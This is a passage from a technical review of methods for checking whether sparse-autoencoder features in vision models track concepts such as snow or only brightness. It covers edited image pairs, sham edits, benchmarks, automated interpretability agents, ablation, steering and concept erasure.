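Masked compositing gives the researcher the most control. A mask M is 1 where the snow is, 0 elsewhere, and in between along a soft edge. The edited picture is

I′ = M · N + (1 − M) · I,

where I is the original and N a picture with the new content, such as bare ground. Every pixel outside the mask stays exactly the same. But suppose snow with a luminance of 0.80 covers 40% of a picture, and the rest has an average of 0.30. The picture's brightness is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.50. Replacing the snow with ground of luminance 0.20 lowers it to 0.26, so a pure brightness feature would respond strongly to this edit. The outline of the mask can also leave a visible seam, and an object's shadow or reflection stays behind if the mask covers only the object.

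Text-guided editing needs no mask. An image model receives the photograph and an instruction such as "replace the snow with grass", then regenerates the whole picture. When it removes an object, it can also remove the shadow and fill in plausible ground, but it can make unrequested changes too. Most photographs of grass show warmer weather, so the editor may well make the trees greener and the light yellower. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes edits by earlier methods that changed a person's apparent gender along with their hair colour. The paper's own method instead decodes images from altered activations. A researcher can limit unrequested changes in text-guided editing by using a mask to paste only the edited region back into the original photograph.

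The third option is to make both pictures from scratch. In a 3D rendering program, the researcher can delete the snow and keep the lamps, the camera and the exposure. The only change in lighting will be the loss of the light that the snow reflected onto other surfaces. An image generator can also produce a pair from two descriptions that differ in one word, but it may rearrange the whole scene.

### Checking the pairs for leaks

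A leak check repeats the measurements of brightness, contrast and colour on both pictures, separately for the edited region and the rest. A text-guided edit of the example above might give these values:

| Measurement | Original | Snow removed |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness inside the mask | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Brightness outside the mask | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Blue-to-red ratio outside the mask | 1.10 | 0.95 |

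The two rows for the area outside the mask should not change. Here that area became 10% darker and noticeably warmer in colour, as if the weather had changed. Averages can also hide a leak, for example when a shadow moves from left to right, so the average absolute difference between corresponding pixels is worth computing too.

The change inside the mask is different, because some of it belongs to the concept. No edit can turn snow into soil without making it darker. The researcher can, however, replace the snow with several materials of different brightness and fit

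dᵢ = γ₀ + γ_L · ΔLᵢ + error,

where dᵢ is the change in activation and ΔLᵢ the change in brightness. Suppose dark soil lowers the brightness by 0.24 and the activation by 5, dry grass lowers them by 0.12 and 3.5, and white sand leaves the brightness unchanged and lowers the activation by 2. The slope is then 12.5 and the intercept γ₀ is −2, which is the effect of losing the snow at equal brightness. Without a replacement as bright as snow, the intercept would rest on extending the line beyond the data.

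### Sham edits

A sham edit makes the same change to the pixels without changing the concept. To imitate the brightness change in the example, the researcher multiplies the linearised pixel values inside the mask by 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The region becomes as dark as the bare ground but keeps the shape and texture of snow. If the feature's activation falls as much as it did when the snow was removed, the real edit is no evidence for the label "snow".

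The feature from the first section whose response to snow depends on the brightness shows how to read the results:

| Edit | Activation before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Bright snow to dark ground (ordinary removal) | 10 to 1 | −9 |
| Bright snow to dark snow (sham) | 10 to 4 | −6 |
| Bright snow to bright ground (replacement at equal brightness) | 10 to 3 | −7 |

Subtracting the effect of the sham edit from the effect of the removal gives −3, which is the effect of removing snow from a dark picture. Replacing the snow at equal brightness gives −7, which is the effect of removing it from a bright picture. Both figures are correct, and the difference of 4 is the interaction between snow and brightness, which a single sham edit would not have revealed.

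Multiplying by 0.25 also reduces the contrast inside the mask to a quarter. If the replacement ground has more contrast than that, the researcher can rescale the region to match the ground's mean and standard deviation. Very dark snow in an otherwise bright scene may also look like asphalt, which is a bigger problem because the sham would then change the concept. The researcher can quickly check for this by asking a few people what they see. The researcher can also run the sham in the other direction, by brightening bare ground to the luminance of snow.

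Text-guided edits need a second kind of sham edit, much like the control for relighting models, because the editor leaves traces in every picture. For this sham, the researcher can ask the editor to replace the snow with different snow or to return the picture unchanged.

### Klotz and colleagues' edited pairs

Klotz and colleagues built two collections of edited photo pairs, synCUB and synCOCO, to test whether SAE units that match an annotated concept also respond when that concept changes. They named each after the photo collection they edited.

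synCUB is built from bird photographs annotated with attributes such as bill shape or breast pattern. Flux2, an image editor, received a photograph, a second picture showing the desired attribute, and an instruction to change only that attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. synCUB contains 2,933 of the 3,063 pairs generated this way and covers 43 attributes.

synCOCO uses everyday scenes and only removes objects, because inserting a car where a table had stood would produce an absurd picture. The kind of object removed is the one with the fewest instances in the scene, or the largest if there is a tie. Of the 9,000 pairs generated, 2,534 were kept.

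The reviews show how often such edits fail. A classifier first flagged doubtful pairs. People then examined the 2,504 synCOCO pairs that had passed and rejected 36.1% of them, mostly because part of the object remained. For the birds, people reviewed only the flagged pairs. A later blind review of a sample rejected 10.7% of the unflagged bird pairs, and the team takes this as the approximate share of errors left in the collection. The true share may be higher, because the blind review rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs, while the original review had removed only about 8% of them.

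### Matching units to attributes

Before testing a unit, the team had to decide which attribute it stands for. They reduced each unit's activation to 1 if it was above zero and 0 otherwise, and compared the result with the annotations on the original photographs. The score was

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the unit's active images that have the attribute, and R is the share of images with the attribute on which the unit is active.

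One attribute may be spread over several units, so they also allowed small groups. Suppose the first six of ten images show a striped belly. Unit A is active on images 1 to 4, so P is 1, R is 0.67 and F₁ is 0.80. The procedure removes those four images from the target and looks for the unit that best fits images 5 and 6. Unit B is active on images 5, 6 and 7. Together the two units cover images 1 to 7, which raises F₁ to 0.92. The procedure stops when adding another unit no longer improves the score or, in the main experiments, when the group has three units. It gives P more weight than R when choosing each unit, because other units in the group can cover the images that one unit misses.

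A large dictionary has more chances of an accidental match, so the team subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. This corrects for chance matches but not for confounding. If the birds with white bellies are also brighter, a trained unit that follows brightness would still match "white belly" better than the untrained SAE's units do.

### The perturbation score

The next step was to test the matched units on the edited pairs. Let I_add be the units matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and I_rem those matched to the attribute that it removes. With z for the original picture's on-or-off activations and ẑ for those of the edited one, the changes for one pair are

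δ_add = max ẑᵢ − max zᵢ over the units in I_add,

δ_rem = max ẑᵢ − max zᵢ over the units in I_rem.

The maximum is 1 if at least one unit in the group is active. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add and Δ_rem, and the final score, called TAPAScore (for "targeted attribute perturbation alignment"), is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

For example, suppose over 100 pairs the units for the added attributes switch on in 40 and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.35. The units for the removed attributes switch off in 30 and on in 10, so Δ_rem is −0.20. The score is 0.55. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for synCOCO, where Δ_add is zero because nothing is added.

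Counting only whether a unit is on or off makes the score easy to read but hides gradual changes. A unit that falls from 9 to 1 counts as unchanged, while one that falls from 0.1 to 0 counts as a full change. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the 32 strongest units for each picture, an edit can also turn a unit off by strengthening a different one, even if the first unit's own input stays the same.

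### The untrained SAE

To check their scores, the team repeated the whole procedure with an untrained SAE and with random activations. In both cases, TAPAScore fell almost to zero on both collections, and the F₁ matching scores also fell clearly. Some established measures did much worse on this check. One, which compares which images lie close together before and after the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

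The untrained SAE's low score is good evidence that an arbitrary disturbance of the picture doesn't produce a high TAPAScore, but it doesn't rule out brightness as the explanation for a high score. A trained unit that followed the belly's brightness would switch on whenever an edit made the belly white, and so raise the score under the label "white belly". An untrained SAE would probably still score low, because it is unlikely to contain a unit that does this cleanly.

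The team also measured how often the matched units for untouched attributes switched on or off. The average was 0.12 for synCOCO and 0.21 for the birds, which they describe as low drift. For the birds, roughly one in five untouched attributes changed state. Some of this is expected, since attributes such as "yellow head" and "yellow throat" may share a unit. But without the same figure for a sham edit, it is hard to tell how much comes from shared units, from leaks and from the editor's traces.

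### Larger dictionaries

The main experiments used SAEs with 128 to 4,096 units, trained on the outputs of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. The four types of SAE differ mainly in how they keep most units at zero.

| Type of SAE | Bird pairs | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | matching improved up to 2,048 units, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply | TAPAScore fell in the largest dictionaries |
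| BatchTopK | matching and TAPAScore rose and fell together | TAPAScore fell in the largest dictionaries |
| JumpReLU | matching improved up to 4,096 units while TAPAScore stayed about level | TAPAScore fell only at 4,096 units |
| Matryoshka | matching and TAPAScore rose and fell together | TAPAScore rose up to 2,048 units |

For the everyday scenes, matching levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 units, while TAPAScore fell. Across the SAEs tested on these scenes, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero for groups of units and negative for single units. A researcher who chose the SAE that best matched the annotations could therefore easily choose one whose units respond less reliably to edits.

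With DINOv2 in place of CLIP, the declines were milder, and the Matryoshka type did best on the bird pairs with its largest dictionaries. The team recommends moderate dictionary sizes, which seems sensible for CLIP but less well supported for other models.

They do not establish why larger dictionaries respond less well. Larger dictionaries may have room for narrower units, such as one for a particular striped species. That unit would match "striped belly" in the photographs, where the species and the stripes go together, but would not switch on when an editor paints stripes on another bird. Some of the team's examples fit this kind of explanation. In a dictionary of 2,048 units, the unit matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball.

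### Do the pairs control luminance?

Klotz and colleagues instructed the editor to preserve the bird's identity and pose and the background, and reviewers checked for unwanted attribute changes, artefacts and leftover objects. But they report no comparison of brightness, contrast or colour between the two pictures in each pair, and they made no sham edits.

How much this matters depends on the concept. Many of the bird attributes are colours, and changing a black belly to a white one has to change the luminance. Changing a plain breast to a spotted one adds contrast. In these cases, a unit could get a high TAPAScore by responding to luminance or contrast in that part of the bird. One example suggests that units can be less specific than their labels. The units matched to orange upperparts were highly active on three birds whose orange was on the underside, so they seem to respond to the colour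 wherever it is.

Brightness is a less likely explanation when the edit removes an object, because removal can brighten the picture (a dark car on a pale road) or darken it (a white van on dark asphalt). A unit that followed brightness would switch on in some pairs and off in others, so its average change would tend towards zero. The changes would not cancel for objects that are nearly always lighter, or nearly always darker, than their surroundings.

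The pairs are public, so anyone could check this. The simplest analysis would split each concept's pairs by whether the edit raised or lowered brightness. A unit that tracks the concept should respond in the same direction in both groups.

### MAIA

Making and checking edits by hand is slow, and a model can have thousands of features, so several systems let a language model plan the experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced an early one, MAIA, built on GPT-4V, a model that accepts both text and images. MAIA writes short programs that retrieve the 15 images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. It then revises its hypothesis and tests again. In one experiment, it added antelope horns to a horse to see whether the neuron responded to the horns.

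To evaluate the descriptions, the researchers had a language model write prompts for images that should or should not activate each neuron, then measured the neuron's activations on the generated images. They tested 100 neurons in each of three vision models. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than an earlier method that only described the images that activated each neuron most, and often about as well as descriptions by human experts with the same tools.

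Like other tests with generated images, this evaluation doesn't separate a concept from its usual brightness. The researchers also report that MAIA still needed human guidance, because it tended to look for confirmation of its first idea and to draw conclusions from a handful of images.

### An agent that checks its own conclusion

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a step to correct such mistakes. Their agent, SAIA, studies the output of a whole recogniser instead of an internal feature, but the method would work for either. After concluding, for example, that "the detector prefers teddy bears in classrooms", SAIA generates ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. If the two sets of scores don't separate, it looks for a better explanation and tests again. It stops after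 at most ten rounds, and most runs took two to four.

The team built 130 recognisers with a planted preference, so that they would know the right answers. Each combined an object detector with a second model that checked for an attribute. For example, a "bus" recogniser with a preference for red gave its full score to red buses and a reduced score to other buses. The 18 kinds of preference included materials, backgrounds and the age or gender of people in the picture.

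Of the 130 recognisers, 25 depend on colour, and these pair each of five objects (bus, umbrella, tie, kite and frisbee) with red, green, blue, black and white. In a separate plot for colour, SAIA's descriptions predicted the recognisers' scores better after more rounds, but the team gives no figure for how often SAIA named the right colour. None of the 130 depends on lighting, although SAIA's instructions list lighting among the things to consider. The black and white recognisers come closest, but the benchmark can't show whether SAIA would distinguish a preference for white buses from one for brightly lit buses.

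SAIA did better overall, though not by a wide margin. A language model judged which of two descriptions was closer to the planted preference. For strong preferences, it chose SAIA's description over those of three simpler methods in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. SAIA's advantage was larger when a recogniser required two attributes at once, such as a red bus in a city. It found both attributes in four of five such recognisers, while a MAIA-like agent with the same tools found both in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five. For a bench recogniser that responded to wood or to a beach, it concluded that the preference was for traditional park benches in natural settings.

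That last result matters for lighting because a feature that responds to either snow or strong light has the same structure. An agent that finds the response to snow may stop looking and miss the response to light. Five recognisers are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, but the failure is plausible.

Li and colleagues also tested SAIA with a faulty image generator. They replaced half of SAIA's prompts with empty ones, and in 80% of these trials it detected the problem and adapted. They also biased the generator towards men or women while SAIA studied a tie recogniser biased towards men. SAIA found the recogniser's bias every time, but needed more rounds when the generator was also biased towards men. A generator that nearly always makes snow bright could similarly delay the discovery of a brightness feature.

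Preferences that SAIA found in ordinary models also held on real photographs, but sometimes much less strongly. For example, SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises a wine glass better in certain settings. CLIP's average score on generated images was 0.27 in those settings and 0.21 elsewhere, but on real photographs it was 0.21 and 0.20. The generated images may have differed in ways the description doesn't mention. SAIA's final check compares high and low groups of separate, unpaired pictures, which can also differ in brightness.

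Edit quality is another weak point. The documentation for SAIA's editing tool includes an instruction to avoid the word "remove" and ask for a replacement or a change of colour instead. This is sound advice, since synCOCO's reviewers had to reject many object removals. An agent without human reviewers may base some of its conclusions on failed edits.

### AnyBottle and the recolouring question

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work in such experiments by building a classifier that uses only a small selection of SAE units, which leaves fewer features to test. From a dictionary of 8,192 units, it kept an average of 34 for a simple task with ten classes and 447 for skin lesions. An open-source version of MAIA then names each selected unit.

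The agent starts from a written summary of the four images that activate the unit most. It can retrieve more images, generate or edit images, and see where in an image the unit responds. After at most 25 rounds, it has to give a label, a description and a confidence between 0 and 100.

Under its instructions, the agent treats a name such as "dog" as a first guess and has to find out whether the response depends on shape, texture, colour, a particular part of the object or the background. To test whether the concept survives "recoloring/desaturation", in the prompt's words, the agent should recolour one of the top images or turn it grey, then measure the activation again. It should explicitly rule out any attribute that the unit does not need.

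Asking this question is better than naming a unit from its top images, but it does not cover brightness or lighting. A brightness unit labelled "snow" could pass the greyscale test and keep its name. A text-guided editor may also change the brightness while removing the colour, which would make it unclear which change affected the unit. Calculating the grey image directly from the pixels would avoid this problem, and applying a global gain would test brightness with almost no extra work.

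The agent can also skip the experiments, since the prompt allows it to answer immediately if the top images seem decisive. A unit can therefore be named without any test of whether it depends on colour. The stated confidence is the agent's own estimate, and the agent is instructed to mention in that statement if it had no tools to run the test.

Stammer and colleagues do not report how accurate the names are, for colour or anything else, and leave checking them to future work. They describe one failure, in which the agent named a unit "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activated it probably showed a chainsaw handle. The unit responded consistently to mechanical parts with a handle, so the name was too specific. They recommend that a person check every name, which is feasible for a few dozen units but would take much longer for the 447 in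 the skin-lesion classifier.

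## Intervening on the model's activations

A researcher can also change a feature's activation inside the running model and let the later layers continue from there. This shows how the feature affects the rest of the model, whereas editing the picture shows what activates the feature. A feature that tracks only brightness can still make a model answer "snow" if later layers have learned that bright pictures often contain snow.

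### What drives a feature and what it does

Suppose a model computes its score for "snow" as 0.5z + 3t. The feature z follows brightness, and t follows the texture of snow.

| Picture | z | t | Score for "snow" | Score with z set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow in sun | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Snow at dusk | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| White sand in sun | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grass at dusk | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

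Setting z to zero (ablation) lowers the score for sunlit snow from 5 to 3. Raising z to 10 on the picture of grass (a form of steering) lifts the score from 0.5 to 5, the same as for sunlit snow before ablation. Both results are good evidence that the model uses z when it classifies a picture as snow. But z has the same value on sand as on snow, so "snow" is the wrong label for what z responds to.

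Real features often differ in this way, at least in language models. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 2,600 SAE features from one model and 4,200 from a larger one. For each feature, they listed the 20 words that rank highest when its direction is translated directly into vocabulary. An input score measured how many of the words that activate the feature are on that list. An output score measured how much amplifying the feature raised the probability of a word on the list. Few features scored high on both. One feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it did not produce sensible text about anything primary. Another had an input score of zero but an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. High input scores were typical of features in the first half of the layers, and high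 output scores were typical of those in the last third.

These scores rely on word lists, so they cannot be used directly on image features. The distinction still applies, because a later layer may use a feature for something other than what activated it.

### Finding the region that drives a feature

Many vision models are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let each patch's activations depend on all the other patches in every layer. A feature can therefore be most active at one patch because of something in another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they labelled "Despair". In one picture, its most active patch was on the background floor, but the activation came from spilled pills elsewhere. The feature activated only when the picture contained both the pills and a frowning face.

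They found such causes by attribution, which works backwards through the layers from the feature's activation and divides the credit among the input patches. To check the result, they started with a blank image and inserted the original patches one at a time. If the patches with the most credit drive the feature, inserting them first should restore its activation quickly. Doing so restored the activation faster than inserting the most active patches first, with a modest gain even for features whose active patches matched their meaning.

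Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. The mismatch between the active region and the region driving the feature was rare before layer 9 and peaked at layer 22, where it affected about 14% of the features. So the most active patch usually shows what drives the feature, but exceptions are common enough in late layers to matter. A researcher who measures the brightness of the active patch may be measuring the floor when the pills are driving the feature.

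Attribution shows which region of an image activates the feature, but not which property of that region matters. If it highlights a patch of sunlit snow, the feature could be responding to the snow or the sunlight. The insertion test has the same limit. Adding patches of snow to a dark canvas also adds light, so the activation of a brightness feature would recover quickly too. Darkening only the highlighted patches in the original photograph would be a more useful next step.

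### Ablation and steering

An SAE feature with activation z contributes z times its decoder direction w to the list of activations h. To multiply the feature by a factor γ, the researcher changes h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w.

A factor of 0 ablates the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. The researcher can also set the feature to a chosen value c using h′ = h + (c − z) · w, which works even where the feature was inactive. For a feature that is a direction v of length 1, ablation is h′ = h − (v · h) · v. The effect is the difference between the model's output with h′ and with h.

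An ablation's result is easy to misread if two directions overlap. Suppose the brightness feature's direction, w, has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for snow texture. Ablating the feature when its activation is 4 then also lowers the reading along the texture direction by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The "snow" score may fall because the model has lost the texture, even if it doesn't use brightness. Repeating the ablation with random directions of the same length and overlap with the texture direction helps to check for this. If a feature is active on every picture, zero can also be an unnatural value for it, and replacing its activation with the average is less disruptive.

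Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested how many features in CLIP have a clear effect on its output. They replaced a feature's activation with a high value at every patch and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. In one late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features met their threshold for steerability, a measure that is high when a feature has a large effect on a few words. About 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. Features below the threshold may still be useful, since some may work only in combination and the vocabulary may have lacked the right word for others.

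Joseph and colleagues' ablation experiments show that a feature for something that merely accompanies a concept can affect the model's answer. CLIP classified photographs of celebrities, half of whom were blond, as men or women. The researchers ablated features with a higher average activation on blond people. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups (men and women, blond and not) rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at the best layers. Ablating single neurons chosen in the same way barely helped. The published percentages fit a test set with 180 photographs per group, so the gain would be only six photographs, and the best layers were picked from twelve. But worst-group accuracy rose in all twelve layers, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

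For birds photographed against land or water, ablating background features raised the worst group's accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6% at the best layer and made no difference at several others. When the team accepted a drop of up to four points in other groups, the worst group's accuracy reached at most 86.7% for the celebrities and 36.6% for the birds.

None of this shows what the "blond" features respond to. Blond hair is lighter than most other hair, so a feature that tracked hair brightness would pass the same selection, and ablating it could improve the answers just as much.

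### Swapping activations between two pictures

A swap uses two pictures and so connects both questions. The researcher runs the model on a base picture but gives the feature the value it had on a source picture:

h′ = h_base + (z_source − z_base) · w.

Swapping the feature's activation between two pictures can change the output only if the feature differs between them and later layers use it. The choice of pair therefore determines what the swap measures. If the pair is two photographs of the same scene under different lamps, the swap measures how much of the lighting's effect on the output passes through the feature. Measuring how much of the concept's effect passes through it requires a pair made by editing only the concept.

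In the example above, the brightness feature gives these results:

| Base picture | Source picture | Score for the two pictures | Base score after swapping z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow in sun | Snow at dusk | 5 and 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Snow in sun | White sand in sun | 5 and 2 | 5 |

Swapping z reproduces the whole effect of dusk and none of the effect of replacing snow with sand. Ablation could not have shown this, because it lowered the score for both sunlit pictures by 2. But if the concept pair also differs in brightness, swapping z will appear to reproduce part of the concept's effect, so swaps need the same leak checks as other uses of edited pairs.

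Researchers can also swap along a direction d of length 1:

h′ = h_base + (d · (h_source − h_base)) · d.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how intervening along a badly chosen direction can create an effect that the model does not normally have. Suppose one number in the model is 0 for a dark picture and 4 for a bright one, but no later layer reads it. A second number is 0 for both pictures, and the output is three times this number. The direction (0.71, 0.71) mixes the two equally. Replacing the dark picture's component along this direction with the bright picture's turns (0, 0) into (2, 2), so the output rises from 0 to 6. The model then seems to use brightness, although swapping either number alone would not change the output.

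Swapping the entire list of activations exposes the problem, because it turns (0, 0) into (4, 0) and the output stays at 0. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend this comparison for any direction that training has selected. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole effect only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the mixed direction contributes 6 and the direction perpendicular to it contributes −6.

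Their cases come from language models. A published direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where swapping everything scores 100%. For movie reviews in one small model, a learned direction changed the answer three times as much as the full swap at the last step before the output. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the full effect rather than maximize it. The algebra also applies to vision models. A direction trained to produce as much "snow" as possible may well include everything that leads the model to that answer, including brightness, so its large effect would be little evidence that the label is right.

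### Removing brightness and testing the concept again

Another approach is to find the direction v that predicts brightness, ablate it from the activations using the formula above, and check whether the model still distinguishes snow from other things.

The researcher can remove the brightness direction in an early layer, let the model continue and measure the snow feature in a later layer. If the feature still responds to snow, that response didn't depend on the removed direction. If the response disappears, either the feature was tracking brightness or the removal also damaged the information about snow.

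The expected damage depends on how much the snow and brightness directions overlap. Removing the brightness direction leaves 1 − ρ² of the snow direction's squared length, where ρ is the cosine between the two. This is 64% for a cosine of 0.6 and 19% for 0.9. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) tests the extreme case in small networks that compress 16 quantities into four numbers and then reconstruct them. In 30 networks, two of the quantities used exactly opposite directions. Removing the direction of one made it undetectable, as intended, but also raised the average squared error for the other from 0.020 to 0.046.

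An oblique projection can delete one of two directions and leave the other intact, as long as they are not parallel. But Samanta and colleagues prove that it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. This minimum is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and 2.3 for 0.9, so the intervention may disturb the model in a new way.

Removing one direction also may not remove brightness, because another weighted sum of the activations can still predict it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes an older method that trains a linear classifier, removes its direction and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the concept. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that does this in one step while changing the activations as little as possible. It relies on a proof that linear classifiers cannot use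 activations to predict the class if and only if all the classes have the same average activations. A researcher could apply it here by sorting photographs into bright and dark and making the average activations of the two groups equal.

That step goes wrong if brightness and snow are correlated in the photographs. In the collection from the section on statistical checks, 900 of the 1,100 bright photographs show snow (82%), compared with 100 of the 900 dark ones (11%). The difference between the two averages therefore contains the effect of brightness plus 0.71 times the effect of snow. Removing this difference also removes part of the snow signal and could make a snow feature look like a brightness feature. It is safer to estimate the brightness direction from lighter and darker copies of the same photographs, because the effect of snow then cancels.

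Correlations between concepts limit such removals. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tried to erase 40 attributes, one at a time, from CLIP's representations of face photographs. Its method changes the activations in small steps and keeps them close to those that natural pictures produce. The erasure could lower the accuracy of classifiers for five other attributes by at most one percentage point on average. Within that limit, 39 of the 40 attributes could be erased when the other five were those least correlated with the target, but only 19 when they were the most correlated. For "male", the most correlated attribute was wearing lipstick, with an absolute correlation of about 0.80.

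Linear removal was also incomplete. After LEACE and the repeated-classifier method, a small neural network could still predict the erased attributes with accuracy 4 to 7 points above that of always guessing the more common answer. Later layers of a vision model are also nonlinear, so they may recover brightness that no linear classifier can detect. A snow response that survives linear removal is evidence against a simple brightness explanation, but it does not rule out a nonlinear one. A useful check before retesting the concept is whether a nonlinear predictor can still estimate brightness from the altered activations.

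### Distractors in concept directions

The direction can be wrong even if brightness and snow are uncorrelated. Researchers often use the weights of a "snow" classifier as the snow direction, but the weights that best detect a concept may differ from the way the concept changes the activations.

Suppose one activation in a model rises by 1 with snow and by 1 with brightness, and a second rises by 1 with brightness only. Subtracting the second from the first detects snow perfectly, so a classifier will learn the weights (1, −1). But snow itself changes the activations by (1, 0), so steering along the classifier's weights would lower the second activation as well as adding snow. An output that rises only with the second activation would then fall, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that snow reduces it.

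Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such unrelated influences distractors. Instead of classifier weights, they propose the pattern vector

h_pattern = Cov(a, t) / Var(t),

where a is the list of activations and t is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest. With this coding, the formula gives the average activations with the concept minus the average without it. In a two-dimensional simulation, they built a classifier whose output did not depend on the concept at all. The pattern vector correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, while the sensitivity computed from classifier weights changed with the angle of the distractor.

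In one experiment, they made brightness a shortcut for sorting X-rays of children's hands into five age groups by brightening 20% of the training images in one group. They could produce each image with and without the change, so they knew the true effect of brightness on the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image-classification network, pattern vectors were closer to this effect than classifier weights were, although the classifiers separated bright and normal images better.

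They then retrained the networks with a penalty, (∇f · h)², on using the estimated direction h, where ∇f describes how the output responds to small changes in the activations. The table gives accuracy on test images that all had raised brightness. The two classifier columns differ in how the weights were fitted.

| Network | No correction | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Pattern vector |
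|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50% | 70% | 63% | 75% |
| ResNet-50 | 48% | 55% | 55% | 59% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Vision transformer | 38% | 48% | 62% | 61% |

The pattern vector was best or tied in three networks and almost tied in the fourth. For VGG-16, it also kept accuracy on normal images at 78%, while the support vector machine's direction reduced it to 69%. This supports using pattern vectors to change a model's use of brightness, though their advantage depends on the network.

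However, pattern vectors do not solve the problem of correlated concepts. In the two-number example, if the share of bright photographs is 70 percentage points higher with snow than without, the difference in averages is (1.7, 0.7) instead of (1, 0). The classifier's weights would still be (1, −1) and still detect snow correctly. Classifier weights can therefore be better for detecting snow, as Pahde and colleagues acknowledge for detection in general. For steering, a pattern vector has to be computed from photographs in which brightness and snow are unrelated, or from pairs that differ only in snow.

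### Features learned from correlated concepts

An SAE also learns from a collection of data, and it could merge two concepts into one feature if they are correlated there. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in two language models. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled the correlations between these concepts, for example by changing how often sentences about science had positive sentiment. They trained several kinds of SAE, and classifiers for comparison, on the models' activations for these sentences. Most methods identified the concepts about equally well at all correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that.

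The next experiment set a feature to five times its highest value in the training data and measured the change in all the concepts. A selectivity score divided the change in the intended concept by the summed changes in the unrelated ones. For most of the SAEs, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.33, so the unrelated changes added up to three or four times the intended one. There were seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense" or "news", so each changed about half as much as the target on average. Some individual features had much higher scores.

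This happened even though most features had appeared to respond to only one concept on earlier measures. It happened almost as much when the correlation in the training sentences was 0.1 as when it was 0.9, so correlation in the SAE's training data can't be the main cause. Apparently, a feature can respond to one concept and still affect many others.

That general warning probably applies to vision models, because SAEs work the same way there. But the result doesn't establish 0.5 as a safe limit for them, because the sentences came from a simple grammar with four categorical concepts, whereas brightness varies continuously and mixes with reflectance in every pixel. Mueller and colleagues also varied the correlation only in the data for the SAEs and classifiers, leaving the language models unchanged. A vision model has usually been trained on images of bright snow, so its representations of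 snow and brightness may already overlap before anyone trains an SAE.

### Turning altered activations back into pictures

If altering a feature changes a model's answers, the feature matters, but the change doesn't show what the feature represents. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) make the effect visible by turning the altered activations back into an image. They used DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP 2, which learned from images and text. For each model, they trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the patch activations of the second-to-last layer.

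The intervention on patch p is the scaling formula from above,

h′_p = h_p + (γ − 1) · z_p · w,

applied only to the patches that together account for 80% of the feature's activation, and to at least four. Adding the change to the original activations, instead of using the SAE's reconstruction of them, keeps the SAE's other errors out of the picture. The altered activations pass through the remaining layer, and a decoder, a separate network trained to rebuild images from such activations, produces the picture. Comparing pictures for a weakened and an amplified feature then suggests what it represents.

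To test whether this helps, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, different kinds of evidence about a feature. The model then had to predict which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The photographs in each pair were similar overall but differed sharply in the feature's activation. Each row of the table covers 1,000 features with five pairs each, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

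| Photographs and model | Strongly activating examples | Plus weakly activating examples | Plus decoded interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American birds, DINOv3 | 66.3% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| North American birds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB birds, DINOv3 | 64.3% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB birds, SigLIP 2 | 63.1% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
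| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
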